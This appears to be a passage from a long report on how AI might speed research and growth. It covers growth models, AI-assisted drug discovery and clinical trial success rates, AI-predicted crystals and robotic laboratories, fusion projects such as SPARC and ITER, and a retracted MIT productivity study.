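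Trammell noticed that nearly all these models have the very odd implication that cutting the range of products fast enough would produce infinite output in an arbitrarily short time. For example, 1,000 researchers might spread their work over 100 products, each improving by 2 percent a year. If growth is proportional to the number of researchers per product, concentrating on ten products would raise it to 20 percent a year. The models also assume that large quantities of old products can make up for the lack of new ones, so the narrower range would not prevent output from growing without limit.

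In his working paper *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026), Trammell calculates that permanently returning to the variety of goods available in early modern times would be worth as much as a one-off hundredfold rise in living standards. Assuming severely diminishing returns to research would avoid this conclusion, but he considers that assumption empirically questionable.

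If the models were right anyway, automated researchers could bring extremely fast growth just by coordinating on a few products, even if they were no smarter or more numerous than earlier generations of human researchers. Trammell thinks this unlikely, since any country, firm or philanthropist could have coordinated human researchers this way long ago.

Bloom and colleagues show that research productivity falls for particular goods, but this need not slow long-run growth, because firms may abandon a product once it becomes too hard to improve and start again with another. In a model of this kind by Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026), each firm eventually runs out of ideas and closes, new firms arrive with technologies that still have room for improvement, and long-run growth stays constant.

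Trammell guesses that the growing difficulty of finding ideas explains most, but not all, of the fall in research productivity. He also worries that people who forecast the effects of AI, himself included, have relied too heavily on semi-endogenous models, partly because Jones, their leading proponent, has long been interested in AI.

### If new inventions replace old ones too quickly

Invention also has to pay. In models of creative destruction, an inventor earns a monopoly profit until someone invents something better. The invention is worth

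value = yearly profit / (interest rate + rate of replacement)

An invention that earns $10 million a year until a better product replaces it is worth $67 million if the interest rate is 5 percent and a better product arrives every ten years on average. If a better product arrives every year, the invention is worth $9.5 million, and if one arrives every month, about $0.8 million. Faster progress lowers the reward for further progress, so growth settles at a rate where invention just covers its cost. Trammell and Korinek note that many of these models already treat capital as the only input to research and still do not predict explosive growth.

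Aghion and colleagues show that AI could reduce growth. In their model, each advance begins with a general breakthrough, which arrives as a by-product of using the previous technology. People then develop a product that uses it. If breakthroughs take ten years, products take five, and each advance raises productivity by 30 percent, growth is about 1.7 percent a year. If AI cuts the wait for a breakthrough to one year, a new product has less time to earn money before the next one threatens it, so fewer people work on products. If development then takes 29 years, growth falls to 0.9 percent. As the wait for breakthroughs approaches zero, human research and growth do too.

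Aghion and colleagues point out two ways to avoid this result. If machines can also develop the products, growth can become explosive again. And if faster breakthroughs cost money, nobody will pay for them once too few people are left to turn them into products, so the wait would not shrink that far.

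## Drug discovery: which stages AI shortens

The ideas equation treats research as a single activity that goes faster when more people or machines work on it, but developing a medicine involves several very different activities. AI can analyse data and propose molecules in days, while testing a drug means giving it to people and waiting to see the effects. Drug development therefore shows how much faster research becomes when AI speeds up only some stages.

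### Eroom's law

For about six decades after 1950, the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved roughly every nine years and fell about 80-fold overall, according to the review *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*. Researchers call this trend Eroom's law. The name is "Moore" spelled backwards, after Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. At that rate of decline, the industry has to raise its spending by 8 percent a year to keep the number of new drugs constant.

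Most drug development spending goes to drugs that fail. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimates the average cost of a new drug between 2000 and 2018.

| What the estimate includes | Cost per new drug |
|---|---|
| The successful drug alone | $173 million |
| Also the drugs that failed | $516 million |
| Also the return that investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited | $879 million |

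Failures make up 39 percent of the full cost of developing a drug, and waiting makes up 41 percent. Other estimates of the full cost are higher. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* cites estimates of about $1.3 billion, based on public data for 63 drugs, and about $2.8 billion, based on confidential data from ten large companies. To reverse Eroom's law, AI would have to speed up development, make trials cheaper or reduce the number of drugs that fail.

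### What AI does at each stage

Drug development usually takes 10 to 15 years from start to approval, according to *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*. It begins with choosing a target, usually a protein whose activity the drug is meant to change. AI can help by combining data on gene activity in diseased tissue with published research and patents, then ranking the candidates. Most AI programmes skip this step. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) finds that the largest share use AI to design a molecule for a target that biologists already know.

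To design a molecule, chemists need to know the shape of the protein it should attach to. AI models such as AlphaFold predict protein shapes almost as accurately as experiments do, according to *Artificial intelligence in respiratory medicine*. Other models propose molecules that might fit, and chemists make and test the most promising. Insilico Medicine (2026), a company that develops drugs with AI, says it needs 12 to 18 months to reach a drug candidate, compared with the usual 2.5 to 4 years, and makes only 60 to 200 molecules per programme.

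AI can also search through existing molecules. To develop Mprosevir, a Chinese drug for COVID-19, chemists screened 49 billion compounds in the laboratory and found more than 100 promising ones. An AI model narrowed these to nine within days, and six of the nine proved highly active, according to *China's first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times based on the developers' account.

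After safety tests in the laboratory and in animals, the drug goes into human trials. The next table uses US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) figures reproduced in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

| Trial phase | Participants | Question | Length | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | 33% |
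| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Does it beat the other options, and does it stay safe in a larger group? | 1 to 4 years | 25–30% |

By these figures, about 6 of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3. Published estimates of the share that wins approval are slightly higher, at 8 to 10 percent.

Even at their longest, the three phases add up to less than seven years, but clinical development as a whole took 10 years in 2025, up from 8.9 in 2024. Brian O'Dwyer, who runs trial operations at IQVIA, a company that conducts trials for drug makers, gives these figures in Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). Some of the extra time falls between trials, when companies decide whether to continue and prepare the next one. Recruiting patients took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 in 2024.

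Companies already use AI to find suitable patients, set up trial sites and handle data, and O'Dwyer thinks it could also shorten the gaps between trials. He gives no measurements of time saved, and the industry's totals got worse in 2025. Singh (2026) reports in *AI in drug discovery* that in December 2025 the FDA approved an AI tool for use in drug trials for the first time. The tool helps pathologists score liver biopsies but does not change how long patients have to take the drug.

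### The rentosertib trial

Insilico's drug rentosertib has gone further in development than any other whose target and molecule both came from AI. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease that usually kills within two to four years of diagnosis. Existing drugs slow the damage but do not reverse it. Insilico's software ranked the protein TNIK as the best target, and its generative models designed a molecule to block it. The company had a drug candidate after about 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, and then tested its safety in 78 healthy volunteers.

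In June 2025, *Nature Medicine* published the results of the first trial in patients, which was phase 2a. Insilico's researchers enrolled 71 people at 22 sites in China and randomly assigned them to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking what. The trial mainly tested safety, but doctors also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath.

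Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* reports that lung capacity rose by 98 ml on average in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 ml in the 17 on placebo. The 95 percent confidence intervals for these changes were 11 to 186 ml and −116 to 76 ml. Treating the groups as independent samples gives a difference of 119 ml, with a confidence interval from slightly below zero to about 250 ml, so chance could still explain it. The trial would have needed about 37 patients per group, twice as many as it had, for an 80 percent probability of detecting a difference of that size.

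AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that seven of the 18 patients on the highest dose had serious adverse events, compared with three of the 17 on placebo, although Insilico described the rate of serious side effects as low in every group. Liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment, and the data on quality of life were largely inconclusive. Insilico owns the drug and ran the trial, and its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, was the paper's corresponding author.

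The company has since begun a phase 3 trial comparing rentosertib with a placebo in about 320 patients over 52 weeks, which should settle whether the drug works. The first patient received a dose in September 2026, two years after the last patient finished phase 2a, and the trial registry lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results. That would be more than six years after phase 2a began, about four times as long as Insilico took to choose the target and design the drug.

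### Success rates in phase 1 and phase 2

The best-known comparison of AI drugs with others is a 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues, which ProMarket attributes to Boston Consulting Group, a firm that advises drug companies. They found 75 AI-derived drugs that had entered trials since 2015. Of the 24 with phase 1 results, 21 (about 88 percent) succeeded. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that four of the 10 with phase 2 results succeeded.

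*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains why the two rates might differ. Phase 1 mostly tests whether the molecule is safe and how the body absorbs and removes it, while Phase 2 tests whether acting on the drug's target helps patients. On this reading, AI has become good at designing molecules that are safe and that the body handles well, but it is not yet much better than people at choosing targets.

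The phase 2 result covers only ten drugs, and four successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere between 12 and 74 percent. Estimates of the industry's ordinary phase 2 rate also differ. ProMarket puts it at about 40 percent, the same as for the AI drugs. The investment data firm PitchBook puts it at 29 percent, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*, and by that benchmark AI would have a sizeable advantage. The historical phase 1 rates that people usually cite range from 40 to 65 percent, but the FDA's figure is 70 percent, which makes the AI drugs' 88 percent less remarkable.

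Roland, who works at IQVIA's research institute, compares AI programmes at small drug companies with other programmes at companies of the same size. Over the latest three years, 75 percent of the AI programmes succeeded in phase 1, well above their peers, and the two groups did equally well in phase 2. Roland finds no sign that AI merely pushes weak drugs through phase 1, which should lead to more failures in phase 2. He cautions that the group of verified AI programmes is small and that success rates for the whole industry have not changed. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a more recent figure of 45 percent for phase 2 success at companies built around AI, also from limited data.

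A higher success rate for AI drugs would not prove that AI caused it. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites Bender and colleagues, who point out that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. Matching companies by size does not remove this difference. The best test would compare AI and conventional drugs aimed at the same targets.

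Several AI drugs have already failed. Recursion's REC-994 showed limited efficacy, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*. Verge Genomics' drug for the nerve disease ALS did not get past an early trial, according to *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026). DSP-1181 had a good safety record in phase 1, but its developers dropped it, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*.

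### The drugs closest to approval

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that Nimbus Therapeutics discovered and Takeda is developing. In two phase 3 trials, 69 to 71 percent of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 percent on placebo. One of the trials had 1,108 participants, according to RTTNews, and the drug also did better than apremilast, an existing pill. AJMC (2026) reports that more than 90 percent of the patients who responded kept the benefit through week 60. Takeda announced in September 2026 that the FDA had accepted its application, and Takeda expects a decision in early 2027.

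This is the strongest clinical result for any drug described as AI-designed, but AI played a limited part in it. Nimbus used physics-based simulations and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds against an already known biological target. Its head of research, Peter Tummino, has said he would not use the term "first AI-approved drug" for a compound from 2020.

Mprosevir has conditional approval in China, where its developers took three and a half years to go from first identifying the candidate to completing the trials. AI helped narrow down the compounds and improve the chosen one, but the initial search used a laboratory method. Generate Biomedicines used AI to optimise an asthma antibody that is now in two phase 3 trials, each with a planned 786 participants. Results should come in late 2028 or early 2029.

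### Faster discovery or fewer failures

Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, with five spent finding it and preparing it for human trials and seven spent on the trials and the regulator's review. If AI eliminated the first five years, the trials and review would still take seven, so development would be about 1.7 times as fast. If AI halved the first five years, development would take 9.5 years, which is about 1.3 times as fast.

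Shortening development does not increase the number of drugs approved each year unless companies start more projects. A company that puts 20 drugs a year into trials and succeeds with one in ten gets two approvals a year. If AI cuts development from 12 years to seven, the approvals arrive five years earlier, but still at two a year. Cheap, fast discovery would let the company put 40 drugs a year into trials, but it would then have to pay for twice as many trials and find twice as many patients.

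A higher success rate raises the number of approvals without more drugs entering trials. The next table follows 100 drugs from the start of phase 1, using the FDA's shares and 27.5 percent for phase 3.

| Assumption | Pass phase 1 | Pass phase 2 | Pass phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA figures | 70 | 23 | 6 |
| Phase 1 success rises to 88% | 88 | 29 | 8 |
| Phase 2 success rises to 45% | 70 | 32 | 9 |
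| Both | 88 | 40 | 11 |
| Phase 2 and phase 3 success both double | 70 | 46 | 25 |

The fourth row combines the best reported rates for AI drugs and gives 1.7 times as many successes, the same factor as the speed-up from eliminating the first five years. The last row gives four times as many successes, which would require AI to get much better at choosing targets, because phases 2 and 3 test whether the drug helps patients.

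If spending per drug entering trials stayed the same, every doubling of the success rate would undo nine years of Eroom's law. In practice the gain would be smaller, because more drugs would go on to the expensive later trials. Even if no drug ever failed, successes would rise only about 16-fold from the FDA's rates, so the industry could not recover the whole 80-fold loss without making trials much cheaper.

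### Decades of biology in a few years

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes the far larger claim that powerful AI could compress the progress human biologists would make in 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10 years. He has in mind AI that does all of a biologist's work, including designing and directing experiments, not just analysing data.

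Amodei accepts that experiments and trials take time, but he argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so companies need huge studies to detect the benefit. He says a drug that works very well can get through trials much faster, as the COVID-19 vaccines did.

The statistics partly support him. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a benefit, a trial needs roughly

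patients per group = 16 / d²

where d is the average benefit divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients differ from one another. If d is 0.5, the trial needs about 64 patients per group. If AI found a drug twice as effective, it would need 16, and recruitment would be much quicker.

Companies run large trials partly to find side effects. Zasocitinib works so well that about a dozen patients per group would have been enough to show that it beats a placebo, yet one of its trials enrolled 1,108 people. If the FDA approves the drug in early 2027, about seven years will have passed since Nimbus identified the compound.

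The time a drug takes to show a benefit also depends on the disease. A mild case of COVID-19 usually ends within a couple of weeks, which helps explain why Mprosevir's developers finished so soon. Lung fibrosis progresses over years, so rentosertib's phase 3 trial has to treat each patient for 52 weeks, no matter how well Insilico's software designed the drug.

Others in the industry are more cautious than Amodei, although they were not answering his essay. Singh, a consultant on AI in drug research, writes that AI can speed up early discovery but has not solved the problem of clinical success rates. According to ProMarket, trials and the failures within them account for most of a drug's cost, and AI has so far made almost no difference there. O'Dwyer thinks overworked trial sites are a problem technology alone cannot fix, though his company sells the staff and services that would help. Zhavoronkov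 and his co-authors, who have more reason than most to be optimistic, wrote in the rentosertib paper that nobody yet knows whether AI can bring a lasting change to drug development.

Amodei's claim is about scientific progress, which could speed up well before new treatments reach patients. If AI produced excellent drug candidates tomorrow and trials still took the 10 years they took in 2025, the first drugs would reach the market at about the end of his 5 to 10 years. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) forecasts that companies will launch 70 to 80 new drugs a year worldwide over the next five years, about the same as the 79 in 2025. The forecast assumes historical success rates, but most of the drugs it covers are already in late-stage trials, so better discovery methods can do little to change the number of launches.

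## Materials and fusion: from prediction to working hardware

A new alloy does not need clinical trials, so AI might speed up materials research more than it speeds up medicine. Better materials could make the motors, magnets and batteries in robots cheaper. Fusion, which joins light atomic nuclei to release energy, could power the robots. In both fields, AI makes predictions quickly, but people then have to build things to find out whether the predictions are right.

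### How a model predicts whether a crystal is stable

A crystal is a pattern of atoms that repeats in every direction. Chemists call it stable if its atoms cannot reach a lower energy by rearranging into other crystals.

Suppose that elements A and B form a compound AB, releasing 0.6 electronvolts (a unit of energy) per atom. The four atoms in a proposed compound, A₃B, could instead form one unit of AB and leave two atoms of pure A, which would release 0.3 electronvolts per atom on average. If forming A₃B releases only 0.25, the compound tends to split up. If it releases 0.35, it is stable by a margin of 0.05. On a graph of energy against composition, the convex hull is the line through the lowest points, and stable crystals lie on it.

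Researchers usually calculate these energies with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate way to solve the quantum mechanics of electrons. DFT is too slow to check every conceivable crystal, so GNoME, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, first estimates the energies with neural networks. According to *A Survey of AI for Materials Science* (2025), the networks are trained on existing DFT results and pick out promising candidates. These are checked with DFT, and the results are added to the training data.

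GNoME found 2.2 million structures that looked stable compared with the crystals already known, but only 381,000 remained stable when the new structures were also compared with one another. With the older entries, that made 421,000 stable crystals, according to *Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r2SCAN stability verdicts* (2026). The same paper compares GNoME's results with those of another version of density functional theory (DFT) and finds that the differences depend on the chemistry.

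The margins are often so small that such differences matter. One compound of titanium, platinum and germanium has an energy 45 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom below the hull of competing crystals in the Materials Project database, but 103 thousandths above it in another database, Alexandria.

### Objections to GNoME's crystals

The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri found little evidence that GNoME's candidates were new, credible and useful all at once. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) summarises their objections. Many entries are known crystals with a few atoms swapped or the symmetry slightly changed, and others combine so many elements that chemists doubt anyone could make them.

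Stability is also a poor guide to usefulness, because a stable crystal may conduct badly, crack easily or contain an expensive element. GNoME greatly enlarged the list of candidates, but finding a better battery material still requires making candidates and measuring their properties.

### A robotic laboratory

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes crystals by mixing and heating powders. *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026) describes its closed loop. Software picks targets that databases list as stable, language models trained on published recipes suggest which powders to mix, and robots carry out the recipe. Another model then uses X-ray diffraction data to identify the crystals that formed. X-rays scatter off the rows of atoms in a crystal and produce peaks at angles that depend on how the atoms are arranged.

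If the target has not formed, the software suggests another recipe. Some of the A-Lab's team described ARROWS³, an algorithm for this step, in *Autonomous decision making for solid-state synthesis of inorganic materials* (2023). Two powders sometimes react early to form a very stable by-product, which leaves too little energy to drive the reaction towards the target. The algorithm learns from failed attempts which powders do this and chooses others.

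In 2023, the A-Lab's team reported that it had made 41 of 58 new target compounds in 17 days with little human help. Leeman and colleagues re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the 41 were new. About two thirds were probably known compounds in which elements randomly share positions that the prediction had assigned to particular elements. Most of the rest had already appeared in the literature.

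The A-Lab's team has since published a correction. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), the correction confirms 36 of the 40 reported successes among 57 targets and treats the other four as inconclusive. The team also clarified that "new" meant new to its prediction software, and that it had counted partly disordered versions of a target as successes.

The 17-day campaign still shows that robots can run a synthesis laboratory with little supervision. It tried about 3.4 targets a day. At that speed, a single A-Lab would need around 310 years to try all of GNoME's 381,000 crystals, but the work is easy to divide, so 310 laboratories could do it in a year.

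### How often predicted crystals form

An independent test gives a better idea of how reliable the predictions are. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) chose 34 three-element compounds that large databases list as stable or nearly stable. They melted the ingredients together in an electric arc, held some samples at 1,000 °C for a week, and examined them with X-rays.

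| Result | Compounds |
|---|---|
| Formed a predicted stable structure | 6 |
| Formed another structure with the same composition | 2 |
| Formed the predicted pattern with elements mixed up | 10 |
| Formed a different mixed crystal | 1 |
| Split into several other compounds | 11 |
| Did not form the predicted structure, with the result otherwise unclear | 4 |

Only three of the six compounds in the first row were entirely new. Two others had already appeared in the literature, and the sixth has a structure type that chemists had seen in the same three elements at a different ratio.

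Standard DFT searches describe perfectly ordered crystals at absolute zero, but atoms tend to mix at high temperatures. For an alloy of hafnium, molybdenum and iridium, the prediction put molybdenum and iridium in separate positions, which would produce an extra X-ray peak at 23.6 degrees. The peak was missing, so the two metals had mixed across those positions.

A separate model that estimates the risk of mixing from composition alone would have helped. It put the risk at 20 percent or less for the three new compounds and above 50 percent for most of the disordered ones. But several compounds with very low estimated risk still split up, so this filter removes only one cause of failure.

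The table compares other experiments that Di Gianluca and colleagues review with their own result.

| Candidates | Attempted | Formed |
|---|---|---|
| One well-understood chemical family | 16 | 15, all at new compositions |
| Sulfides and selenides in systems with no known compounds | 15 | 0 |
| Targets from databases, tested by Prein and colleagues | 16 | 7, of which 6 were probably already known |
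| The A-Lab's targets, after the correction | 57 | 36, including known and partly disordered ones |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues' targets | 34 | 3 new compounds in a predicted structure |

These rows use different definitions of success, so they do not give a single rate. The best result came from a family of crystals whose stability chemists already understood well. Low success rates may be acceptable if experiments are cheap, since a laboratory that tries 34 candidates and gets three new materials may still work faster than one that relies on intuition. But in that case the number of experiments limits progress, so a longer list of predictions does not help.

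### Faster experiments

Self-driving laboratories, which choose their own next experiment, have made the most progress where samples are easy to handle. In chemistry, mobile robots carry samples between instruments, and software combines the measurements to choose the next step. Laboratories that handle liquids in narrow tubes can work much faster than the A-Lab. In 2025, Milad Abolhassani's group at North Carolina State University reported collecting at least ten times as much data as earlier systems by measuring continuously while the mixture changed, instead of waiting for each reaction to settle.

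Such a measurement may only show how a slightly different mixture changes the colour of a known material, so it is not equivalent to one of the A-Lab's compounds. *Generative design of inorganic materials* concludes that autonomous experiments are still hard to scale for inorganic materials that need high temperatures, complex processing or several production steps. Many structural metals and ceramics in machines are in this group.

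### The disowned MIT paper

None of these experiments measures whether AI makes a company's researchers more productive. In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper claiming to measure this. He reported that AI-assisted teams at a company with more than 1,000 researchers discovered 44 percent more materials, filed 39 percent more patents and produced 17 percent more product innovations, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted* (2025).

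Economists had good reasons to want this result. Toner-Rodgers wrote that the company had introduced the tool to teams in random order, so comparing teams would show the AI's effect. He also claimed to follow discoveries through to products, a process that growth models normally compress into one equation. According to Futurism's *More than just embarrassing*, the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu called the paper "fantastic", and the Wall Street Journal, *Nature* and The Atlantic covered it.

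In May 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had no confidence in the paper's data or in the truth of its research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. Privacy rules prevented the university from publishing the details of its review. Acemoglu and his colleague David Autor, who are thanked in a footnote to the paper, joined the statement because the paper was already influencing projections about AI and science. The paper's figures are not evidence for either large or small gains, so any forecast that relies on them needs another source.

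### What AI does for fusion

The easiest fusion reaction to start joins deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, into helium and releases a neutron. The fuel has to be hotter than 100 million degrees, which turns it into plasma, a gas of charged particles. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnets to keep plasma away from its walls.

Engineers measure a fusion reactor's performance by Q, the fusion energy released divided by the energy that heats the fuel. A power plant needs Q well above 1. If it turned 40 percent of its heat into electricity and its heaters were 50 percent efficient, it would need a Q of 4 just to run the heaters.

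Researchers have used AI for three tasks in tokamak research, one of which is shaping the plasma. The TCV tokamak in Lausanne has 19 magnetic coils, and engineers normally design separate controllers for the plasma's position, current and shape. In 2022, Jonas Degrave and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center replaced these with one neural network. They trained it in a simulator, scoring it on how closely the plasma matched the desired shape, and then ran it on the real machine without further training. It adjusted the coils 10,000 times a second and held several shapes, including two separate plasmas at once. This made it easier to try new shapes, but the experiments lasted only seconds and were not meant to reach a high Q.

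Another job is avoiding disruptions, in which the plasma suddenly escapes control and can damage the machine. In 2024, Jaemin Seo and colleagues reported an AI controller for DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. The controller could predict one common cause, the tearing of the magnetic field, up to 300 milliseconds ahead, and it changed the heating and the plasma's shape to prevent the tearing. Such models learn from past disruptions, but operators of much larger machines cannot risk many, so the models would have to apply what they learned on small tokamaks to the larger ones.

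AI also speeds up simulation. In October 2025, DeepMind announced a partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), an American company building a tokamak called SPARC. They planned to use DeepMind's plasma simulator, TORAX, to look for good ways to run SPARC before it starts, and to train its controllers. CFS is also developing a digital copy of the machine with Nvidia and Siemens. CFS's chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, said this would "compress years of manual experimentation into weeks of virtual optimization", according to Power Magazine's *Research Brings Results in Search for ‘Holy Grail’ of Clean Energy*. Nobody can check that claim until SPARC produces plasma to compare with the simulations.

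### SPARC

SPARC relies on high-temperature superconductors, which carry very large currents without resistance and so allow stronger magnets. At a given ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure, fusion power per cubic metre rises with the fourth power of the magnetic field. SPARC's field can reach 12.2 tesla, compared with 5.3 tesla for ITER, the much larger international tokamak in France. That gives SPARC up to 28 times the power per cubic metre, so it can be far smaller.

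In Shankland's *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (2026), CFS says it designed SPARC to reach a Q above 10, which leaves room for error in reaching 1. The company had tested 13 of the main magnets by August 2026. So far, only the National Ignition Facility in California, which uses lasers, has exceeded a Q of 1. Shankland works for CFS, and SPARC has not yet made any plasma.

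Mumgaard put SPARC at about 80 percent complete in late July 2026 and gave no completion date, according to Power Magazine's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*. By October, Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) was aiming to switch SPARC on in 2027, according to Cadena 3's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems recibe $85 millones para mejorar semiconductores de fusión*. CFS has raised $4 billion. It plans a 400-megawatt power plant, ARC, in Virginia for the early 2030s, and the plant is still going through permitting.

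### ITER and building time

ITER's vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the plasma, consists of nine sectors. Each is installed with two magnets and a thermal shield as a module of about 1,100 tonnes. Workers lowered the seventh module into the machine in November 2026, with gaps as small as 48 millimetres on either side, according to Chip.pl's *Tak wygląda budowa jednego z najważniejszych reaktorów jądrowych świata* (2026). The last two should follow by mid-2027, about six months ahead of the schedule ITER adopted in 2024.

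ITER is due to start research in 2034 and to use deuterium and tritium in 2039. It will not generate electricity. The 2039 date is four years later than planned in 2016, according to 24tv.ua's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла*.

Workers at ITER have become much faster at assembling modules. The first one, module 6, took 18 months, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Record performance brings ITER assembly back on track*. Module 7 took 7.4 months, according to ITER's *Sector module lift*, and module 9, the seventh to go in, took 5.3 months, according to IT之家's *全球最大“人造太阳”第 7 个真空室模块吊装就位，安装进度超四分之三*. Assembly time followed an experience curve like those for factory products, falling by roughly a third with each doubling of the number of modules. It therefore halved about every 1.6 doublings, which is within Forethought's range for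 hardware costs.

Practice did not prevent the most expensive mistakes. In 2023, workers had to remove the first module, partly because chlorine left over from silver plating had caused microscopic cracks in the cooling pipes of the thermal shields. ITER's *A summer of substantial progress* (2026) reports that the repair took three years, and that workers removed about 11 kilometres of pipe and ground away a tonne of silver. They also spent three years repairing the edges of the sectors so that they could be welded. A simulation could have predicted the cracks only if someone had thought to include traces of chlorine.

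Next, twelve robots will weld ITER's nine sectors together without warping the ring, according to Hochwarth (2026) in *Der 1400-t-Hub war nur der Anfang*. Even so, ITER expects its welding programme to last five years. Materials laboratories can run hundreds of furnaces at once, but many of ITER's jobs have to wait for earlier ones. For example, the last module cannot enter the assembly tool until the one before it has left.

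### Neutrons and tritium

Some questions about materials will remain even after SPARC and ITER work. About 80 percent of the energy from the deuterium-tritium reaction leaves with the neutron, which has no electric charge, so magnets cannot hold it. Neutrons hit the wall, knock atoms out of place and create helium bubbles that can make steel brittle. The neutrons in today's nuclear reactors mostly have much less energy, and no existing machine can expose samples to fusion neutrons at the intensity and for the time that a power plant would. Spain and its European partners are building a facility near Granada to do this. AI can suggest alloys to test there, but the samples still have to receive years' worth of neutrons, and only a more intense source can shorten that time.

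Tritium is also scarce, because half of it decays every 12 years. A plant producing 1,000 megawatts of fusion power, or 400 megawatts of electricity at 40 percent efficiency, would burn about 56 kilograms a year if it ran continuously. The world's civilian stock is a few tens of kilograms. Fusion plants therefore have to make their own tritium by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which produces tritium when neutrons hit it.

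Each reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, so the lithium blanket needs extra neutrons to make up for losses. If the blanket makes 1.05 tritium nuclei for each one burned, and a new plant needs 5 kilograms to start, the surplus of 2.8 kilograms a year would take 1.8 years to supply another plant. If the blanket makes only 1.02, this would take 4.5 years. Tritium supply would therefore limit how fast fusion plants could multiply, however quickly robots could build them. SPARC has no breeding blanket, and ITER will test only small sections of one.

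### Effects in a growth model

Cheap energy would raise the level of output in today's economy, but not its long-run growth rate. If energy enters the Cobb-Douglas function with an exponent of 0.05, firms spend 5 percent of output on it. If its price then halves, firms use more energy and investors build more machines, which eventually raises output by about 6 percent. A 90 percent fall in price eventually raises output by about 20 percent. Spread over 20 years, the 20 percent gain adds about 0.9 percentage points to yearly growth, and then the extra growth stops. The gain is smaller if energy and other inputs are gross complements.

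Fusion may not make energy this cheap. Its fuel would cost little, but fuel for existing nuclear reactors is also cheap, and their electricity is expensive mainly because the plants are expensive to build. A fusion plant would have to be cheap to build, and nobody has built a fusion power plant yet.

Building with fewer resources matters more when machines make machines. The economy described earlier, which produced only machines and power plants, grew 84 percent a year. If a power plant took half as many resources to build, growth would rise to 110 percent, and the economy would double in seven and a half months instead of ten. Abundant energy would also ease any limit that scarce fuel places on growth.

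Better materials could make every kind of machine cheaper. In the Solow economy, halving the cost of machines has the same effect as doubling the saving rate, which raises output only once. In the robot economy, it doubles the replication rate, r, from 0.5 to 1 and raises growth from 20 to 45 percent a year. But if one material accounts for a tenth of the cost of machines, making it free would raise r only to 0.56 and growth to about 23 percent. Larger gains would require materials that change the design of the machine, as superconductors did for SPARC.

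The effect on the economy also depends on how many machines people build with the new technology. Even if ARC opens on time, it will supply less than a thousandth of American electricity. Supplying a tenth would take about 120 plants of the same size.

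## How progress in one field speeds research in others

Better chips speed up simulations of plasma and crystals, and better crystals can go into magnets, batteries and chips. When progress in one field helps another, economists call the gain a spillover. In the robot scenario, spillovers may let two fields accelerate together even if each would slow down alone.

### Several fields linked by AI

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) build a semi-endogenous growth model with several research sectors in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* AI may do all the research in one sector and only a little in another. Discoveries and automation in one sector both make research in the others more productive.

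A simplified version has two fields, software and chip design, and a fixed number of chips. Let N be the number of virtual researchers that the chips can run. Software that is 1 percent more efficient raises N by 1 percent, and so do chips that are 1 percent faster. If AI does a share f of the research in a field and a fixed number of people do the rest, the ideas equation becomes

growth of A ∝ A^(−β) N^(fλ)

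By the same reasoning as for a single field, this field contributes fλ/β to the loop gain. Growth accelerates only if the loop gain exceeds 1.

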